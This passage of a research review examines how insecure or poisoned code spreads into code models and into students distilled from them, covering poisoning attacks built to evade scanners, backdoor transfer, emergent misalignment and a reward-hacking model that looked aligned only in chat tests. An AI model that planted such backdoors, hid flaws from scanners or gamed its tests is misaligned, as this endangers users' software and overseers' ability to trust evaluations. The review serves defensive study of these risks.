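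Although every function in the fine-tuning data was vulnerable, the model wrote the flaw in at most 38% of its completions, and in only 2.3% for cross-site scripting. The same functions would probably have a smaller effect in an ordinary corpus, where they would be mixed with many safe functions that do similar jobs.

The main weakness of this experiment is that the team compared the fine-tuned model with the original, and the appendix doesn't describe a control model fine-tuned on safe functions from the same scripts. Some of the rise could therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the insecure code.

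### More flaws after training on text without code

Fine-tuning on text that contains no code can also change how many problems appear in a model's programs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of security research on AI coding tools, report an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They fine-tuned some copies of each model on ordinary online comments from Google's Civil Comments collection and others on an equal-sized set of toxic comments from the same collection.

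Each copy answered the HumanEval problems five times. Bandit and Pylint, a general checker for Python code, examined the answers. The rate of findings rose by a relative 16% after training on ordinary comments and 34% after training on toxic ones. The copies solved at least as many problems as before.

The increases averaged 27.3% for Llama and 9.5% for Qwen. Wu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's specialised training in code protected it. Longer training raised the increases to 30.9% for Llama and 24.2% for Qwen after eight passes through the comments.

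Wu and colleagues conclude that training on everyday language erodes what a model has learned about secure code, but their measurements support a weaker claim. HumanEval consists of short puzzles that seldom involve a database, a web page or untrusted input, so a model has few chances to write an exploitable flaw. Pylint mostly reports general programming errors. The team switched off several warnings unrelated to security, but some of what they counted as vulnerabilities may just be careless code.

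If the effect is real, then in any experiment that compares a fine-tuned model with the original, a small rise in insecure code after fine-tuning on insecure code could have happened with other data too. The effect is much too small to explain the elevenfold rise in *Poison with Style*, although the two teams used different tests. This problem does not apply to the comparisons between copies trained on filtered and unfiltered data, because both copies in each pair trained on the same kind of code.

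Wu and colleagues also tested whether flawed code has an effect when it appears in a prompt rather than in training data. They chose 200 vulnerable functions from BigVul, a collection of C and C++ code with known vulnerabilities and their repairs. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, either the vulnerable function or its repaired version with identical instructions, a matched comparison that the training experiments lack.

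Showing the vulnerable version raised the rate of flaws by between 1.0% and 5.5%, depending on the model, which is within the range of chance. The result held when the instructions asked the model to imitate the pattern it saw. About 45% of the answers had a flaw either way. The models' tendency to write vulnerable code is therefore mostly in place before they see the prompt, and one repaired example does little to change it.

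### How much of the literature tests a cause

Most published evidence on this question comes from weaker designs than controlled experiments. He and colleagues reviewed 114 papers, ten of which link vulnerable training code to insecure output. They describe only one of the ten as an experiment that changed the training data. In that experiment, researchers planted a backdoor in examples of hardware description code, which engineers use to design chips, and the trained model produced the planted flaw when given the trigger. This shows that a model can learn a flaw someone deliberately attached to a trigger, but not whether it would pick one up from ordinary code.

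The other studies in the review examine either the training data or the code produced with a model, but not both. One team gave GitHub Copilot the code that came before known vulnerabilities and found that it reproduced the vulnerable version more often than the repaired one. Jahanshahi and Mockus searched The Stack v2 but did not train a model. Two more studies examined how securely people program with an AI assistant. These studies are consistent with flaws passing from data to model, but they cannot rule out other causes.

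The review by He and colleagues cites the experiment by Improta and colleagues for its finding on invalid Python but does not include it among the ten papers on vulnerabilities. Xia and Alalfi's experiment is not among the ten either. Adding both would bring the number of training experiments to three, only one of which is both large and free of a planted trigger. The review covers little published after 2025, so newer experiments may exist.

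### Effects outside programming

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training on insecure code can change how a model behaves in ordinary conversation, as well as the code it writes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python and the assistant answers with code containing a vulnerability that it doesn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code for more than 80% of new tasks of the same kind.

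Betley and colleagues then asked the model trained on insecure code open questions unrelated to programming. Its answers included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful to people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment because the training examples contained none of these views.

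"Emergent Misalignment" has controls that are closer to the ideal design than those of the filtering experiments. One copy of GPT-4o was trained on secure answers to coding requests and did not become misaligned. Another was trained on insecure code, but with the requests rewritten so that the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. That copy did not become misaligned either, so vulnerable code alone did not cause the misalignment seen in the main experiment. The likely difference is that in the original examples the assistant was harming someone who had asked for help, and the model generalised from that.

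Betley and colleagues adapted their training examples from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study of backdoors for which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had used the company's model Claude to generate the code. Synthetic code from one developer's model thus changed the behaviour of another developer's model. The flaws were deliberate, however. Claude generated them for research on harmful behaviour, and Betley and colleagues removed comments and other signs that would have revealed them.

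An ordinary synthetic corpus also contains examples in which a user asks for a database lookup and receives version A without a warning. But all 6,000 examples in the experiment were vulnerable, while a typical corpus probably has a small percentage of flawed answers mixed with millions of harmless ones. The experiment does not show that such a mixture would make a model hostile, and the lack of any reported effect from the large public code corpora suggests that it usually does not.

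Later work has reproduced and extended the effect. Betley and colleagues published an expanded account in *Nature* in January 2026, reporting misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with harmful advice about medicine, finance and sport, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Insecure code is therefore one of several kinds of narrow, harmful data that can cause it.

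Further training can hide misalignment without removing it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by fooling the tests and had become more broadly misaligned. After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style evaluations but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. The flaw in its training data was cheating rather than vulnerable code, so the two cases may not work identically. But a developer who fine-tunes a model on a flawed corpus, adds safety training and then checks it only in conversation could miss the same kind of damage.

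## Poisoning experiments and what scanners miss

In most of the experiments above, nobody picked the insecure code for its effect on a model. An attacker could pick code for that purpose and publish it where crawlers will collect it. Researchers have tested versions of this attack since 2020. Their results are also relevant to accidental flaws, because the researchers know exactly how many harmful files they planted, while nobody knows how many an ordinary corpus contains.

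### Two ways to poison a code model

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) distinguished data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker can only add files to the repositories from which a developer collects training data. In model poisoning, the attacker trains the model on harmful files directly and then passes it on, for example by publishing it for download. Data poisoning gives the attacker less control, but far more people could attempt it, because every owner of a collected repository can change its files.

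Popularity is a common but weak test for including a repository. Schuster and colleagues found that about 600 stars placed a project among the 5,000 most popular Python repositories on GitHub, and people can buy stars. The daVinci-LLM corpus required only ten stars.

The attack also works only if a programmer accepts the model's suggestion, so researchers choose flaws that look plausible in context, such as an outdated setting whose name resembles the right one. An attacker can also plant a backdoor that affects only one company's or project's code.

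### Attacks from 2020 to 2026

Schuster and colleagues attacked two early code-completion models, Pythia, which Microsoft had built into a programming tool, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They planted three weaknesses: an encryption mode called ECB, which encrypts identical blocks of text identically; an obsolete version of the SSL protocol for secure connections; and too few rounds of computation when deriving an encryption key from a password. A few specially made files were enough to influence the suggestions. In one model-poisoning test, GPT-2 went from never suggesting ECB first to always doing so. When the attack targeted a single project, ECB came first 73% of the time in that project and almost never elsewhere.

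Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TROJANPUZZLE*, moved to models that write several lines at once. They fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of open models from Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files, 160 (0.2%) of them poisoned. In separate trials they planted four weaknesses: cross-site scripting, path traversal, unsafe data loading and SQL injection. For each weakness they cut off 40 unseen files just before the security-relevant line and asked the model to continue. They counted an attack as successful on a file if at least one of ten suggestions contained the exact planted flaw.

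When the poisoned files contained openly insecure code, the attack succeeded on an average of 41.9% of the test files for a model with 350 million parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model had produced the same flaws on about 4%. This measure overstates the attack's success in practice, since a programmer may look at only one or two suggestions. Aghakhani and colleagues also built two less conspicuous attacks. One kept the insecure code out of the parts of a file that scanners analyse and succeeded on 41.3%. The other, which gives the paper its name, never showed the model the complete flaw and succeeded on 20.4%.

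The attacks did worst on cross-site scripting. The insecure pattern planted for that weakness occurred only seven times in 18,310 public repositories, while the one for path traversal, on which the attacks did well, occurred 504 times. Planted examples probably work best when they reinforce a pattern the model has already learned from ordinary code. Longer training weakened the attacks. The success rate for path traversal fell from 72.5% to 45% between the second and tenth passes through the data.

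The attacks of 2024 were harder to detect. CodeBreaker used disguised code that escaped five common scanners, including Semgrep, CodeQL and Bandit. Its makers tested it on older models such as CodeGen. The three main weaknesses it planted were cross-site scripting, disabled checks of a website's security certificate (CWE-295), and programs that accept connections from any network (CWE-200). In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe it as the strongest of the four attacks they tested.

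*Poison with Style* is the most recent of these attacks and uses the largest models. In this case of model poisoning, the attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it and advertises it as secure. The trigger is the formatting of the programmer's existing code, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the request. The main model attacked was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Half of the examples in the final stage of its training were poisoned, a far larger share than in the earlier work.

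On real scripts related to each weakness, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code for 35% (SQL injection) to 95% (cross-site scripting) of the prompts with the trigger. The original model did so for at most about 4%. On random scripts the range was 1% to 83%, since many random functions have no place where the flaw could occur. The same method worked on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and on two smaller models.

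The attack also reduced the model's programming ability more than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives a loss of less than 5% on two benchmarks, but the detailed HumanEval results show losses of 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the weakness. A user who compared the model with the original might notice the drop.

### 250 documents at every model size

Earlier work on poisoning a model's initial training assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the data.

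Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received the usual amount of text for their size, about 20 tokens per parameter, and the others received half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

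When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the clean files to 160,000 and kept the same 160 poisoned ones, the average success of the attack that used openly insecure code fell only from 41.9% to 36.3%. They tried tripling the clean files only for path traversal, and the best result barely changed.

The 250-document figure does not apply directly to insecure code, because it comes from training models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and measure. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found backdoors in code harder to plant, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models. The team also stopped before post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training on clean text continued.

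The figure applies even less to accidental flaws. The gibberish phrase appeared only in the poisoned documents, so no clean document trained the model to respond to it differently. An ordinary corpus contains many database lookups, and every safe one pushes the model away from version A of the lookup function in the first section. A few hundred pasted queries among many safe ones would probably change little. For accidental flaws, the flawed share of the relevant examples is a better guide than the count.

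| Study | Model | Poisoned data | Planted behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | GPT-2, attacked by model poisoning | A few files | Insecure encryption mode | First suggestion: 0% before, 100% after |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 0.2% of files | Four weaknesses | Flaw in at least one of ten suggestions for 20% to 42% of test files, depending on the attack |
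| *Poison with Style* | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Half of the final training stage | Five weaknesses | Flaw in 35% to 95% of answers on related real scripts |
| Souly and colleagues | Models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | Gibberish | Success at every size |

All of these teams poisoned a model and tested it, but none used it to write training data for another model. Experiments that train a student model on a flawed teacher's output cover that step.

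### How a scanner works

A corpus builder's most obvious defence is to scan the code before training on it. A scanner first parses a program into a tree, where a function call might be a branch and its arguments smaller branches. The simplest rules match a pattern in this tree. One rule for SQL injection might flag every call to `execute` whose argument joins several pieces of text. That rule would miss version A, which joins the text one line earlier and passes `execute` only a variable named `query`.

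More thorough scanners follow data through assignments and function calls. Their rules list sources, where outside data enters a program, such as a web form; sinks, the calls where it can do harm, such as `execute`; and sanitisers, which make the data safe. The scanner reports any path from a source to a sink that doesn't go through a sanitiser. In version A, the path runs from `name` to `query` to `execute`.

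Whether `name` is a source depends on the code that calls the function. A scanner can check this in a complete application, but a training corpus often contains only the function or a single file, so the rule has to rely on an assumption. A rule that treats every parameter as hostile raises a false alarm for a function that only receives names from a fixed list, while a rule that treats parameters as harmless does not flag version A.

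Better engineering can reduce these errors but not eliminate them. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every other program. For example, a vulnerable line that comes after a long computation is dangerous only if the computation ends, and no general method can determine whether it will. A scanner that always gives an answer is therefore wrong about some programs. It could avoid misses by flagging everything or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing, but useful scanners make some errors of both kinds.

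Scanners miss many flaws simply because nobody has written a rule for them. Rules also work badly when the flaw is something missing, such as an access check. A page that shows any customer's invoice to any visitor may contain no suspicious call, and to detect the problem a scanner would need information about who is allowed to see the invoice.

### What scanners catch in poisoned code

Scanners do well against undisguised poisoning. Aghakhani and colleagues applied one existing Semgrep rule to the files in their openly insecure cross-site scripting attack, and it found all of them. The later attacks avoided this check by design, which is why the team advises builders to examine comments and documentation as well as executable code.

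*Poison with Style* reports a test of CodeShield, Meta's scanner for the output of code models, on vulnerable code from a poisoned model with about seven billion parameters. CodeShield caught 74.1% of the code with command injection but none of the code with improper input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting. The paper gives no result for SQL injection.

CodeShield probably missed so much of the code because it lacks suitable rules for the three weaknesses other than command injection, although the team presents the result as a sign of how stealthy the attack is. CodeShield caught almost the same share of command injections (73.8%) when the trigger was absent, so it did no worse on planted flaws than on the model's ordinary ones. The team also used CodeQL, another free scanner, to decide which code was vulnerable, so CodeQL had already flagged every program that CodeShield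 missed. The test therefore measured how much the two scanners disagree, not how much vulnerable code would escape both.

The disagreement still matters to a builder who relies on one tool, because a clean report means only that none of the scanner's rules matched. If someone used the poisoned model as a teacher and cleaned its answers with CodeShield alone, every path traversal flaw of this kind would stay in the corpus.

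Suppose an attacker has planted 1,000 files in a corpus of five million, and a scanner catches 75% of planted files and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It removes 750 planted files and about 250,000 sound ones, leaving 250 planted files. If insecure code poisoned a model as gibberish does, those 250 might be enough, though no experiment has established this. The builder would also lose many sound examples of security-relevant tasks, because scanners tend to flag them.

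Scanning a corpus is still worthwhile because it removes the flaws that the scanner's rules cover, and Improta and colleagues found that this makes detectable flaws rarer in the student model's code. But checking the corpus or the student with the same scanner will not reveal the flaws it missed. Running several scanners helps where their rules differ, but the CodeBreaker attack evaded five.

Language models are a possible second check. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 prepare 300 vulnerable samples, half disguised to escape scanners and half disguised further to escape GPT-4. When asked to find any vulnerabilities, GPT-4 identified 36% of the first half and 12% of the second, while GPT-5 mini identified about 95% of each. When told which weakness to look for, GPT-5 mini identified 98% to 100%.

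However, every sample in that test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% on the version that named the weakness. The test also gives no false-alarm rate, which a builder would need before screening millions of programs. The team used GPT-5 to write vulnerable code that GPT-5 failed to detect, so newer reviewers also miss some vulnerabilities, and an attacker can search for them.

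### Defences other than scanning the corpus

Removing near-duplicates might have weakened the attacks of Aghakhani and colleagues, who made their 160 poisoned files from only ten originals. They mention this defence and argue that an attacker could make the copies less alike, but they did not measure how well the defence works. None of these teams measured how much it helps to check provenance, meaning who published a file and whether that person has a credible history. Popularity is a poor substitute for these checks because people can easily inflate star counts.

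Another approach is to look for unusual patterns in a model's internal activity as it processes the training files. Schuster and colleagues tested two such methods. According to Aghakhani and colleagues, both flagged too many harmless files.

Several teams have tried to repair poisoned models. Aghakhani and colleagues tested fine-pruning, which removes the neurons least active on clean code and then trains the model further on clean code. They removed 4% of the neurons in the layers they examined and trained on 10,000 clean files for ten passes. For path traversal, the only weakness they tested, the success rate fell from 80% to 55% for the openly insecure attack and from 55% to 25% for the most concealed one. The model also lost some general ability. When the team added ten poisoned files to the clean ones, three passes of training had no effect on any of the attacks.

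The defences tested in *Poison with Style* achieved less. Adding safety instructions to the prompts changed almost nothing. Further training on about 8,000 secure scripts left the attack's success rate between 60% and 98%, depending on the weakness. For command injection, the share of vulnerable answers to prompts without the trigger rose from 22.3% to 41.6% after this training, but the paper lists the same figures for a different defence, so one of the two entries may be a copying mistake. A technique for steering models towards secure code cut the attack's success rate to about 20%, but the share of answers that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.

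Scanning a model's output for signs of poisoning has produced better results. Yan and colleagues' tool, CodeScan, needs no access to the training data. The user names a weakness and supplies 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would complete securely. CodeScan starts the model's answers with one possible first word at a time and collects what the model writes next. If many answers share the same structure, a language model checks whether that structure contains the weakness.

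The team tested CodeScan on 117 models. Among those with about seven billion parameters, it flagged all of the poisoned models and two of the 27 clean ones. An earlier tool for general language models flagged 70% of the clean ones, because ordinary code is repetitive too. CodeScan took about an hour per scan on average. For one weakness, the team also varied the poisoned share of the training data from about 0.2% to 5%, and found no share at which the attack both worked well and escaped detection. When they planted three forms of the same flaw in one model, CodeScan missed one, but that form seldom appeared in the model's suggestions.

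CodeScan can only find weaknesses that the user names in advance. It also depends on programs that a clean model completes securely, so it is poorly suited to finding flaws that nearly all models produce, such as the unguarded `malloc` line that Blain and Noiseux found.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the harmful files first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This advantage applies to a developer who keeps the training data and has time to examine it. Someone who downloads a model like the one in *Poison with Style* has no training data to inspect, and can only check the publisher and test the model's output.

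## Experiments that train a student on a flawed teacher's output

If someone downloads a poisoned model and uses it as a teacher, its flaws may reach a student that the attacker never touched. Researchers have tested this mostly with planted behaviours unrelated to programming, such as refusing every request that contains a certain word, but at least one team has also tested it with code.

### A coding student with a poisoned teacher

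*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes et al., 2025) considers an attacker who can add a few examples to a teacher's fine-tuning data, for instance by working for a contractor that supplies them, but who has no access to the student. For the coding tests, the researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma2-9B on 5,000 Python tasks from CodeAlpaca with poisoned examples mixed in. They then had this teacher answer 2,500 other CodeAlpaca tasks and trained a student, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, on its answers.

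One planted flaw, in programs that generate passwords, was a line meant to limit the random-number generator to about a thousand starting points, few enough for an attacker to try them all and recreate the password. The other was an import of bs5, a false name for bs4, the library that programs use to read web pages. An attacker could publish malicious code under the false name. The poisoned teacher wrote the password flaw in 75.8% of its test answers, and the student wrote it in 88.5%. The rates for the false library were 58.0% and 77.0%. A clean teacher and its student never wrote either flaw.

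Those zeros make it unusually clear that the student learned the flaw from the teacher. A student might have picked up pasted queries from human code, but almost nobody imports bs5 by habit. The teacher and student also came from different companies, so the flaw passed between them without a shared base model.

The rates count answers that contain the planted code, whether or not an attacker could exploit them. As printed in the paper, the password line assigns a number to Python's seeding function instead of calling it, which would leave the generator with its normal, unpredictable starting point. Execution-based filtering would catch the import of a missing library, which crashes the program, but not the password line, which runs without an error.

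Both students wrote the flaw more often than their teachers did. A student also repeated the planted behavior more often than its teacher when the team put advertisements for an invented company in summaries of product reviews. The teacher, trained on 10,000 examples of which 25 were poisoned, advertised the company in 69.4% of its summaries, and its student did so in 76.9%.

The increase probably came from the student's training data. Summaries made up 500 of the student's 5,000 requests, so at the teacher's rate about 350 of its examples contained the advertisement, fourteen times the 25 poisoned examples in the teacher's fine-tuning data. The team had also kept the ordinary tasks of teacher and student separate, so those 25 were the only summaries of this type in the teacher's data. A real corpus would also contain sound examples of the same task, which would counteract the flawed ones.

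There is weaker evidence that students also pick up their teachers' ordinary working habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent trained on records of Claude's work. The student used every type of action its teacher used but concentrated on fewer of them. The comparison doesn't cover code security, and part of the overlap may come from the tools available to both agents.

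### Backdoors with rare triggers

Most teacher-student experiments concern backdoors, and ordinary backdoors have usually failed to transfer to the student. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used six backdoored versions of Meta's Llama 2 as teachers, each more likely to answer harmful requests when its trigger was present. They distilled each teacher into a clean Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, using logit distillation on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. They then tested the students on 300 harmful requests.

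The students gave harmful answers to between 0.7% and 5.7% of the requests with the trigger present and 1.3% to 4.3% without it, so the triggers made little or no difference. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the trigger words, which appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. The students' training data therefore contained very few examples of how the teacher responded to a trigger.

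However, five of the six teachers had little harmful behavior to pass on, giving harmful answers to only 10% to 37% of triggered requests. The sixth teacher gave harmful answers to 93.3% of them and its student to 2.0%, which is the most informative of the six results. That teacher's backdoor was also poorly hidden, because the teacher gave harmful answers to 12.7% of requests without the trigger.

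In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier step, whether planted content gets into the synthetic data at all. They poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning examples for a Llama 3 8B model, using seven known attacks. Some attacks planted a false fact or a favourable opinion of a politician, and others planted a backdoor. They then had the poisoned models answer ordinary requests and counted how many answers contained the planted content.

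Liang and colleagues put the share below 0.1%, but nine of the 21 combinations of attack and goal in their results exceeded that. The highest backdoor result was 0.45%, and one attack that planted a wrong value for a mathematical constant reached 1.10%, more than half the poisoned share of the teacher's own data. "Nearly absent" still fairly describes most of the results. They inferred that students trained on such data would probably be unaffected.

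To explain the low shares, Liang and colleagues searched more than 4.3 million requests from three public datasets for topics that the attacks had targeted. Between 0.00% and 0.24% of the requests were relevant, depending on the dataset and the topic. In the first section's formula, an attacker can raise w(r), the rate at which the teacher answers a kind of request with the flaw, but cannot control f(r), how often such requests occur. Liang and colleagues argue that poisoning even 40% of the teacher's training data would therefore not put more planted content into the corpus. The 1.10% figure does not fit this account well, because the attack behind it used the reasoning dataset, in which the share of relevant requests rounded to zero.

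In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with much stronger teachers. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and a Gemma model with four billion parameters, to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Across four triggers, the teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of triggered prompts. The researchers then used each teacher to train a student of the same size and a smaller one, with 3,000 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of questions and instructions. None of the training examples contained the backdoor.

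Sequence distillation, which trains students on the teachers' text, did not measurably pass on the refusals. The students refused 1.3% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 2.2% before distillation. Logit distillation on the same prompts raised the average to 31.0%. For the one trigger of the four that the team had built to survive distillation, the average was 57.5% and the highest result was 85.5%. The other three triggers, which were ordinary rare strings, averaged about 22%.

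That 22% is hard to reconcile with De Muri and colleagues' results, since they also used logit distillation with ordinary triggers. The strength of the teachers may explain some of the gap. The planted behaviours also differ. A safety-trained student already refuses some requests, so learning to refuse more is probably a smaller change than learning to answer harmful ones. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, so some of their averages may also change if the experiments are repeated.

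How refusals were counted affected the result as much as the training method did. The researchers first searched for the exact sentence that the teachers had learned to use, and found it in none of the students' answers. A language model judge, which agreed with human graders on 98% of a sample of 50 answers, found the refusals that the students had worded differently. A search for a teacher's exact insecure line could likewise miss a student that has learned the same weakness but writes it differently.

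Developers who train on a published corpus can only use sequence distillation, so a backdoor that never fired while the teacher was writing the corpus has little chance of reaching the student. Developers who run a downloaded teacher and train the student on its probabilities don't have this protection.

### Triggers among the student's own prompts

The reassurance also depends on the prompts being free of triggers. An attacker might plant triggers if a builder collects prompts from websites that anyone can edit. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with teachers that refused any request containing a meaningless two-letter string. Each student trained on 3,000 prompts, of which 150 (5%) contained the string. The experiments covered Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters.

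If such a student refuses when a prompt contains the string, it may have inherited the teacher's backdoor or learned the rule from the 150 examples. To separate these explanations, the team trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher, pairing the ordinary prompts with human-written answers and the triggered prompts with the planted refusal.

The team then measured each model's selectivity, which is its refusal rate after the exact string minus its average refusal rate after six similar strings. A model that refuses only after the exact string scores 1, and a model that refuses equally often after all the strings scores 0. The table gives average scores for the experiments with the string at the end of the request.

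| Family | Teacher | Student with teacher | Student without teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |

The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher, so most of the apparent inheritance in those families is learning from poisoned data. Only the Qwen student, the smallest of the three, needed the teacher. When the trigger string appeared at random places in the request, the teacher helped the Llama and Gemma students, but the Qwen student did not learn the trigger with or without the teacher.

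A further test with Qwen separated the effect of the teacher's text from that of its probabilities. Students trained on the text alone scored 0.398. They had seen the same 150 refusals as the students without a teacher, so the improvement came from the 2,850 ordinary answers, which were written by the teacher instead of people. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small model fits model-written text more easily, which may leave it more capacity for the rare poisoned examples. If so, a synthetic code corpus could teach its rare flaws more effectively than human code with the same number of flaws. The team did not test this explanation directly, which would require rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style.

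The students' behaviour also reflected where the string appeared in their training data. Gemma teachers trained with the string at the end of requests also refused 44% to 89% of the time when it appeared in the middle. Their students, which had seen it only at the end, refused 10% to 14% of the time when it was in the middle. Testing these students only with the string in the middle would have made them look much safer than they were.

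With 60 triggered prompts instead of 150, the Qwen students did not learn to recognise the string. With no triggered prompts, no student in any model family learned to recognise it, including those trained on the teacher's probabilities. This seems to contradict Mansurov and colleagues, but Sumit and colleagues counted only refusals that began with the planted sentence, so a student that refused in its own words would have scored zero.

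In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a trigger. Including the trigger in 2% of the distillation prompts was enough to pass the backdoor to students. The attack succeeded on 56.7% of triggered prompts after sequence distillation, 61.7% after logit distillation and 89.2% after on-policy distillation, a newer method in which the student writes the answers and the teacher's probabilities correct them token by token. Filtering the harmful answers out of on-policy training did not stop the backdoor from passing on, because the teacher's probabilities still carried it. The experiments did not involve code.

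| Study | Student's prompts with the trigger | Training method | Attack success in students |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Muri and colleagues | About 1% or fewer | Logit | 0.7% to 5.7% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | None | Sequence | 1.3% on average |
| Mansurov and colleagues | None | Logit | 31.0% on average |
| Sumit and colleagues | 5% | Sequence and logit combined | 16% to 97%, depending on family and position |
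| Fu and colleagues | 2% | Sequence | 56.7% |
| Fu and colleagues | 2% | Logit | 61.7% |
| Fu and colleagues | 2% | On-policy | 89.2% |

In three of these studies (Chaudhari et al., De Muri et al. and Liang et al.), attacks designed to spread to students or into synthetic data did so.

### Why a habit should pass on more easily than a backdoor

A teacher's accidental weaknesses differ from a backdoor in how often they appear. Suppose a builder sends 100,000 requests to a teacher. If 0.01% of them contain a backdoor's trigger and the teacher responds with the flaw every time, the corpus will hold 10 flawed samples. If instead 3% of the requests involve a database and the teacher makes a mistake in 30% of those answers, the corpus will hold 900. Accidental weaknesses may therefore reach students more easily than backdoors do, but this is an inference from illustrative numbers, and none of these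 experiments tested it directly.

The 900 samples would come with 2,100 sound answers to similar requests, which train the student toward the opposite behavior. A trigger has no such opposing examples, so a student needs fewer examples to learn it.

A backdoor's rarity also offers less protection as the corpus grows. At the same rates, a corpus of five million requests would contain 500 samples with the trigger, more than the 150 that were enough to backdoor Sumit and colleagues' students or the 250 documents that poisoned Souly and colleagues' models at every size. If the number of examples matters more than their share, a trigger that is harmless in a small corpus could work in a large one. The trigger would still have to appear in the requests, and an attacker who picks a meaningless string can't count on that.

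Triggers that are ordinary words fall in between. At 0.24%, the highest share of relevant requests that Liang and colleagues found, 100,000 samples would include 240 relevant ones. The behavior CrowdStrike observed in DeepSeek-R1 would be much harder to pass on this way, because mentioning Tibet raised the rate of vulnerable code by only eight percentage points. If 0.01% of requests mentioned Tibet, that increase would add about one flawed program per 100,000 samples.

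Two findings fit the inference about habits. The flaws that Chaudhari and colleagues planted appeared, as a habit does, whenever the request was of a certain type, without a trigger phrase, and they passed on at high rates. However, the attackers chose these flaws and concentrated the planted examples on one type of request.

In a second experiment, Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on two science tests and checked whether students improved on them. Unlike a backdoor, this knowledge needs no trigger. After training on a teacher's answers to Dolly prompts, which were unrelated to the tests, the smallest student scored 57.3% on the easier test if its teacher had been fine-tuned on it and 49.2% if not. On the harder test, the scores were 31.3% and 26.3%. The team ran this comparison with a clean teacher for only one student.

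Habits that appear more often are easier both to pass on and to find. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about nine with the database mistake and probably none with the triggered flaw. A builder who looked only at database answers would see the mistake in almost a third of them, if the scanner or reviewer recognised it.

### Traits that pass through code that doesn't mention them

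An inspector could in principle recognise habits and backdoors of this kind from the teacher's answers or probabilities. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a trait from data that never refers to it, which they called subliminal learning. In the main experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a teacher told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code.

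If carelessness about security were a trait of this sort, a teacher could pass it on through secure programs, and a scanner would find nothing to remove. This is a conjecture, and the two 2026 studies that dispute the cause of the effect mostly tested harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal.

Blank and colleagues trace the effect to a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to its internal activity. They found that telling a teacher to love an animal has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's output. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the training data, students acquired almost none of the preference. The explanation also held when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased text. Students generally did not acquire preferences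 that the vector could not produce in an untrained copy of the model.

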